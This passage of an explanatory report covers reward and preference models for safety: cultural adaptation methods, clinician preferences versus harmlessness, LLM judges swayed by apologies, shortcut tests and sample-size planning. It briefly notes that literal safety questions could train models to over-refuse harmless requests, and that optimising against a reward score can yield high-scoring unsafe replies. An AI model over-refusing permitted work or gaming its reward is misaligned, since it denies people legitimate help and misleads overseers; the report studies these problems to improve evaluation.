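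In experiments, the sets matched people's splits better than the best possible single reward model that predicts a unanimous vote on every pair. This baseline is weak because, on the three replies, its average squared error is 0.107, compared with 0.031 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which predicts probabilities.

Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models whose rankings differ unusually often from the population's. This gives limited protection for safety, because the test averages over all kinds of pairs. A reward model that matches people's rankings on everything except threats would pass if threats were rare in the data.

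### Adapting a general model to one community

A developer can instead start from a reward model trained on broad data and adapt it to one country. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, call their method SCPO. They first score every pair from the country with the general model, and remove pairs on which it clearly agrees with the annotators. They then train on the rest with the Bradley–Terry loss, multiplying each label's loss by

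min(e^((r(w) − r(l))/β), 1).

Here r(w) and r(l) are the general model's scores for the replies the annotator chose and rejected, and β controls how sharply the weights fall. With β = 1, a label counts fully if the general model scores the chosen reply higher, and about a quarter as much if it scores the rejected reply 1.4 higher. This weighting is meant to capture subtle differences from the general model while discounting extreme ones, which are more likely to be mistakes.

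Oh and colleagues tested SCPO on general preferences from seven countries in PRISM. Their baseline was the same starting model, trained on all of a country's labels, and its average accuracy was 62.1%. The basic version of SCPO reached 62.7% with about 40% of the labels, and the tuned version reached 63.4% with 58%. The largest gain was in Mexico, from 60.9% to 67.7%, but the reported percentages are consistent with a Mexican test set of only 122 pairs, so the gain would amount to about eight comparisons. With a larger reward model, Tülu 3, the best version of SCPO beat the baseline by 0.15 points on average.

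The choice of labels did matter with the smaller model. Accuracy was 63.7% when Oh and colleagues chose pairs with the general model, and 60.3% when they kept the same number at random with the same weighting. But SCPO learned few of the judgements that distinguish one country from others. On test pairs where annotators disagreed with the general model, the tuned version matched the annotators' choice 28.7% of the time, hardly more than the baseline's 27.4%. Training on the filtered pairs without reducing any weights raised this to 63.0%, but overall accuracy fell to 46.9%.

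The weighting can also preserve the general model's mistakes by discounting labels that contradict them. A Canadian participant asked whether they were too old to learn Japanese, and preferred an encouraging answer to a reply that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language". The general model scored the second reply 6.25 higher, so with β = 1 the participant's sensible label would have a weight of only 0.002. A country's strong objection to a reply that the general model rates as safe would also lose influence.

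### Including the culture in the question

One reward model can serve several groups if it takes the culture as input along with the request and the reply. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye et al., 2026) trained such a model to judge conduct in 19 cultures. It turned about 1,600 recorded norms into 4,192 questions about everyday situations that don't state the relevant norm. In one, a colleague in Germany has to decide whether to open a farewell gift in front of everyone. Opening it is expected there, but general reward models preferred a polite reply that recommended waiting.

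Each culture has an average of about 209 questions for training and validation. A language model, not people, scored the candidate replies, and Yuan and colleagues converted those scores into comparisons. They then used their reward model to choose the best of 16 replies. On their own test, the chosen replies scored 3.92 out of 5, compared with 3.83 for replies chosen by the best general reward model and 3.60 for replies chosen at random. The same kind of automatic judge produced the training labels and scored the test, which may have favoured their model.

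CultureForest, a separate benchmark, provides better evidence. The new model's choices scored 60.2, compared with 56.9 for random choice, and all seven general reward models did worse than random. This shows that culture-specific training can help, but the norms concern propriety, and the method assumes one right answer for each culture.

Survey answers can also help when labels are scarce. *PLURAL* (2026) converts a survey into about 500,000 artificial preference examples for 20 countries. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged replies from models trained on these examples to be more representative of their national values. A survey can show how much a country values tradition, but a developer still has to guess how that value applies to a threatening letter.

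### Scarce labels or assumed agreement

Each of these methods needs fewer human labels from a group because it relies instead on an assumption about what the groups have in common, or on labels from a machine.

| Method | What it shares or assumes | Labels used | Main baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and Brown | Everyone penalises the same unsafe behaviour | 80,000 simulated comparisons per goal | Adding a pooled reward to the new task's reward |
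| Chen and colleagues | Everyone is a mixture of the same prototypes | 10 to 20 per new person, after training on others | Ordinary and personalised direct preference optimisation |
| Halpern and colleagues | A small set of reward models can match the splits | No group labels, but several people per pair | Best single reward model with unanimous votes |
| Oh and colleagues | Large departures from a general model are suspect | About 40% to 58% of a country's labels | Training on all of that country's labels |
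| Yuan and colleagues | Each culture has one right norm per situation | About 209 machine-labelled questions per culture | General reward models |

Training a separate model for each group avoids assuming that the groups agree, but it divides labels that are already scarce. Splitting 800 labels equally among four groups leaves 200 for each model and makes the error in its estimated weights four times as large.

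Suppose one group prefers soft wording 60% of the time and another 40%. Pooling their labels gives an estimate of about 50%, ten points off for both groups. Separate estimates are right on average but vary more from sample to sample. With fewer than about 12 labels per group, the pooled estimate has the lower expected squared error. If the preferences are 55% and 45%, this holds up to about 50 labels per group, and if they are 70% and 30%, only up to two.

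For choosing a reply, though, the order matters more than the percentage, and no pooled order can be right for both groups when they disagree. In the 60/40 example, a majority vote over 11 labels from one group gives that group's correct order about 75% of the time. If the groups agree, pooling helps, because a majority of 21 labels is right 83% of the time. It therefore makes sense to share what the groups agree on and use their separate labels to learn where they differ.

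### Shared directions with local weights

A middle course is to decide attribute by attribute. The developer fixes the direction of attributes that every group considers good, lets each group weigh them differently, and leaves the direction of disputed attributes open. For the letters, group g's score could be

s_g = e^(u₁ + v_g1) × no threat + e^(u₂ + v_g2) × lawful alternative + (m + v_g3) × soft wording.

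All groups share the values u₁, u₂ and m, and each group's v values are its departures from them. Training adds a penalty of λv² to the loss for each departure. A group with no labels therefore gets the shared values, while a group with many labels can move away from them.

As in the monotone networks, the exponentials keep the first two weights positive, which fixes the order within each of the ten dominance pairs that don't depend on whether soft wording is good. The weight on soft wording can be 0.2 in one group and −0.2 in another.

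The penalty determines how quickly a group's own labels outweigh the common value. With λ = 3, if a group has n labels on letters that differ only in wording, its own evidence gets a weight of roughly n/(n + 24) and the common value gets the rest. The group's evidence therefore gets about 17% of the weight with 5 labels, 50% with 24 and 80% with 96.

This combination is still a proposal, because none of the methods above tests it. PAL comes closest, because it shares prototypes across people and gives each person separate weights, but it doesn't fix the direction of any attribute. In one version of PAL, a person's score is a weighted average of the prototypes' scores, so if every prototype ranked a letter above the same letter with a threat added, every weighted average would too. Researchers could therefore test fixed directions by building them into every prototype. They wouldn't need to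 sort people by country, which predicts individual judgements poorly.

The main risk is fixing a direction that a small group rejects, because that group has the fewest labels to reveal the mistake. The developer should therefore repeat the earlier 30-label check within each group. For two attributes in 19 cultures, this would take 1,140 labels.

### Should some safety judgements be the same for everyone?

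Halpern and colleagues reject a shared standard for many tasks but accept that one may be reasonable for safety. One reason is that the people at risk may not be the people whose preferences the model learns. A neighbour who receives a threatening letter has a stake in it even if the sender's community approves of threats. Reproducing every view in proportion could also be dangerous. If 5% of annotators approved of such letters and the developer sampled from a set of models that matched this split, about one request in 20 could produce a threat.

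Oh and colleagues add that cultural alignment could entrench biased or harmful content in the name of representing a community. People could also use the same techniques to tailor propaganda to a region.

A common standard may favor the views of whoever writes it. Language models already over-represent the opinions of Western, developed countries, as Oh and colleagues note, so a standard based on existing labels may present one region's views as universal. A common standard can also be too lenient. For example, a rule based on the majority view among White raters in Homan and colleagues' study would have allowed the chatbot's "lynching tree" reply.

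Local standards don't remove this problem, since a national majority can overrule a minority within the country. Oh and colleagues warn that grouping people by country can hide such minorities. Yuan and colleagues also caution that their norms are not rules for everyone in a culture.

These arguments support a short list of fixed judgements, mainly about serious harm to people outside the conversation. Each group's own labels should support these judgements. Groups could add stricter rules but not remove the common ones. In the earlier example of two groups, the common rule would block the four threatening letters, and the stricter group could also block 101 and 100 for its own users. The developer would still have to decide whose rule applies when the sender belongs to the lenient group and the neighbour to the strict one.

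## How can one tell whether a preference model tracks safety?

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a preference model predicts annotators' labels, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the model tracks safety if annotators chose for other reasons. Suppose both replies are equally safe in 90% of test pairs, and annotators pick the clearer one. A model that ignores safety might predict 80% of those choices and half of the choices in the 10% of pairs where safety differs, for 77% overall. A model that also predicted 95% of the choices in that 10% would reach 81.5%, only 4.5 points higher.

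### What doctors prefer and what they consider harmless

Medical answers are a good test of whether preferences track safety, because clinicians can judge both which answer they prefer and how harmful each one is. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 language models. More than 700 clinicians from over 28 countries made the comparisons without knowing which model wrote which answer. The prompts covered 76 specialties and ranged from short questions to full patient cases.

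The clinicians chose which answer was better, not which was safer. They also rated answers on several criteria, including harmlessness, from −2 (dangerous or seriously misleading) to +2 (strong). Elhassan and colleagues counted a rating of −1 or −2 as a failure. Their table covers 12 of the models, five of which also had to interpret medical images.

| Model | Bradley–Terry score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Image tasks |
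| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
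| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

The most preferred model had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, while the second-least preferred had one of the lowest. A figure in the paper gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and failure, but the numbers in the table give about −0.06, or almost no relationship. With only 12 models, the true correlation could still be moderately positive or negative.

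Elhassan and colleagues warn that the models faced different tasks, so the table does not rank them by safety. The image tasks included heart tracings, where about 90% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy. A model that gets more of these tasks will fail more often even if it is no less safe than the others.

The better evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician chose between two answers and rated both. The preferred answer was more harmless than the other in 54% of cases, equally harmless in 42% and less harmless in 4%. When the ratings differed, clinicians preferred the more harmless answer about 93% of the time. Preference and harmlessness thus match much more closely than the paper's title suggests, although clinicians may rate an answer more generously because they prefer it.

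Many of the pairs that tie on safety presumably contain two harmless answers, so a preference between them has to rest on something else. But two answers can also be equally harmful, and one of them still wins the comparison.

Elhassan and colleagues also tested which ratings predict doctors' choices, using a measure of fit that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.55, while length, clarity and completeness reached 0.59. All the features combined reached only 0.73, so the two groups overlap heavily. They call the second group "surface" features, but an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe. The results show that doctors' preferences mix safety with other qualities, not that doctors disregard safety.

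### Would asking "which is safer?" help?

Asking about safety directly gives annotators less reason to reward an answer for being thorough or well written. Training them can also help. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught people to judge routes in a simple delivery game, either by the points earned or by how far the route fell short of the best possible play. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training made the labels fit the taught standard significantly better. When people then judged a different game, only the points standard carried over, perhaps because the other was tiring to work out. A safety standard may likewise need to be simple for annotators to apply it to unfamiliar requests.

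But asking people a narrower question doesn't help them notice what they would otherwise miss. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that assertive wording strongly biased people's judgements of factual accuracy, even when they were asked about specific types of error. A letter that confidently cites a non-existent law could pass as safe for the same reason.

Language models that act as judges can be misled even more easily. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 of them which of two replies was safer when the only difference was an apology at the start. In one example, the reply opened with an apology and a refusal, followed by the requested conspiracy-theory posts. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with the apology by 97 percentage points, while Command R favoured the version without it by 49. The effect was smaller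 when the judges compared replies from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's replies then changed its win rate by up to 15 points.

These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. The more lasting lesson is that agreement with human labels did not guarantee resistance to such tricks. If most safe replies in a test set contain an apology, a judge that only checks for apologies will match the human labels most of the time.

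Asking annotators "Which is safer?" can also be a mistake for harmless requests, because a refusal is rarely dangerous. Annotators who take the question literally could train the model to over-refuse. Asking "Which reply follows the policy better?" avoids this if the policy specifies which requests to answer.

### Testing for shortcuts

A developer can test for shortcuts by changing a reply's style but not its content, then scoring it again. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) builds this test into training. For each pair, it keeps the rejected reply fixed, edits the formatting, tone, wordiness or stock phrases of the preferred one, and records how far the score gap moves and whether the order flips.

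Suppose a polite refusal scores 2.0 and a threatening letter scores 1.2. Removing the refusal's headings lowers its score to 1.0, so the gap changes from 0.8 to −0.2 and the letter now scores higher. The reward model was relying on the headings. DynaCF would then reduce this pair's weight to the minimum, one-tenth of its normal weight. If the edit had only narrowed the gap to 0.6, the pair would have kept 80% of its weight.

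This method raised accuracy on the safety part of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, from 80.5% to 88.7% for a small model (Qwen3-4B) and from 90.2% to 91.3% for a larger one. On the benchmark's hard pairs, the small model improved from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is still no better than guessing. When Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity only once, before training, the resulting model did worse than one trained the ordinary way, because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts when it was tested.

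The edits may remove useful content, and Liu and colleagues edited only preferred replies. For safety, it can also be unclear what counts as style, as with soft wording in a threatening letter. A developer should therefore use both edits that shouldn't affect safety, such as removing headings, and edits that should, such as removing a threat. The score should stay about the same after the first kind and rise after the second. Flip rates are easier to compare between models than changes in the score gap, because each reward model has its own scale.

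### Bias behind a good benchmark score

Reward models that do well on standard benchmarks can still favour stereotypes. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models, 24 of which had scores on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. Models with higher RewardBench scores tended to be better at choosing safe replies over unsafe ones (correlation 0.67), but the scores were almost uncorrelated with the size of a model's gender bias (−0.09).

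Averages can also hide bias when opposite tendencies nearly cancel out. Skywork-8B, a leading model, picked stereotypical sentences over anti-stereotypical ones 51% of the time overall. But it picked the stereotype 64% of the time for gender and 58% for occupation, compared with 43% for race and 40% for religion.

Two tests of the same bias can also disagree. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns in one test, but in another it chose the gender stereotype about two-thirds of the time, the highest rate of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. The wording of the prompt sometimes affected results too. Adding an explicit instruction to continue the text changed one model's overall preference from anti-stereotypical to stereotypical. Developers should therefore test with the prompt format they will use and report results for each category separately,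 as cultural benchmarks should for each culture.

A preference model can have a low stereotype score and still judge relevance poorly. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most strongly of the five, also preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one 56% of the time. If a developer used it for best-of-n selection, it might pick replies that don't answer the question.

### What a small test set can show

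If a model gets 75% of 400 independent pairs right, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true accuracy is probably between 71% and 79%. In the opening example, ignoring safety lowers accuracy by 4.5 points, which is about as large as this margin of error.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models on the same questions and analysing the per-question differences. Suppose a constrained model gets 78% of 400 pairs right and an unconstrained one gets 75%. If each model judged a different set of 400 pairs, the 3-point difference would have a margin of error of 5.9 points. If both judge the same pairs and disagree on 60, with the constrained model right on 36 and the unconstrained model right on 24, the margin shrinks to 3.8 points. That is still too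 wide to tell which model is better, but with 1,600 pairs and the same proportions, the margin would be narrow enough.

The usual formula for confidence intervals fails for very small test sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets all 40 pairs right, the formula gives 100% with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, gives a more sensible range of 91% to 100%.

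Rare errors are even harder to detect. If a model makes a severe error on one pair in 1,000, a random sample of 400 pairs has a 67% chance of containing none. Finding no errors in 400 pairs only shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.75% (roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs). Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 independent trials to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs 1% of the time. For a failure that occurs 0.1% of the time, it takes about 3,000. It makes sense to build a separate test set of severe cases, such as veiled threats, instead of relying on a random sample to include them.

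### Why shared prompts and raters widen the interval

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. If several pairs share a prompt, a model that misunderstands the prompt may get all of them wrong. If several share a rater, that rater's unusual standard affects them all. *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard correction, which multiplies the variance by

1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of pairs in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group.

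| How the 400 pairs are collected | Variance multiplied by | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All independent | 1 | 4.2 points |
| 4 pairs for each of 100 prompts, ρ = 0.3 | 1.9 | 5.8 points |
| 20 pairs from each of 20 raters, ρ = 0.1 | 2.9 | 7.2 points |
| Both, with no two pairs sharing a prompt and a rater | 3.8 | 8.3 points |

The values of ρ are invented, but Miller found the same effect on a reading test, where accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for estimating the correction, so 20 raters are too few for a reliable interval, however many pairs each one labels.

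Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used existing ratings of toxic comments, where the same raters judged batches of 20. They simulated a comparison between a model that matched human ratings and one with 30% of its ratings altered. Detecting the difference in accuracy took 2,500 ratings when they accounted for the batches, although 500 seemed enough when they ignored them.

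### A test plan for a constrained model

The main comparison should be between the constrained model and an otherwise identical model without the constraint. The developer trains both on the same labels at several budgets, such as 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels, and repeats the training at each budget with several random draws of labels. The number of labels the constraint saves is the difference between how many each model needs to reach the same accuracy.

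The developer should also compute separate scores for the pairs that the constraint decides and the pairs it leaves open. Otherwise, which model scores best may depend on the mix of pairs in the test set. In this invented example, the two mixed sets have the shares of dominance pairs calculated earlier for three and ten yes/no attributes.

| Test pairs | Constrained model | Unconstrained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
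| Decided by the constraint | 97% | 90% |
| Left open | 70% | 75% |
| Mixed, 68% decided | 88% | 85% |
| Mixed, 11% decided | 73% | 77% |

The decided pairs need fresh human labels. If the developer treats the constraint's own order as the right answer, a model that always follows it will score 100% even if people disagree with that order. The earlier check with 30 labels can catch a badly wrong constraint, but ruling out a reversal rate of 1% takes about 300 labels with no reversals. When annotators reverse a pair, someone should read both replies carefully. The annotator may have missed a threat that the constraint ordered correctly, or the reversal may reveal one of the flaws in attribute lists described earlier.

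To test whether the model works for people who didn't help train it, the developer can leave out all the labels from one group of raters during training, test on that group, and repeat this for every group. If the same raters appeared in both the training and test data, the model could score well by learning their habits. The test prompts should also be new. The lowest group result matters as well as the average. With 100 independent pairs per group, the margin of error around an accuracy of 75% is 8.5 points, so this test will detect only large differences.

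The last test comes after another model has been trained against the score, since over-optimisation can produce high-scoring replies unlike any in the original test set. The developer can collect replies at increasing levels of optimisation, for example the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64, and have people compare them and mark each as safe or unsafe. If the score and the share of unsafe replies both rise, the score has stopped tracking safety. Annotators should check especially closely any replies with every listed good attribute, like the earlier letter with the forged court order. Running the same test on the unconstrained model shows whether the constraint made such failures more or less common.

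Testing 400 open pairs, 300 decided pairs and 300 optimised replies takes 1,000 labels, which is more than the largest training budget in the example. Testing separate groups may require extra labels. A developer can reuse the test set for later versions, but repeated use makes it easier to tune the model to those particular pairs. If a constraint saves only 100 training labels, testing it will take more labels than it saves unless the developer would have run most of these tests anyway.
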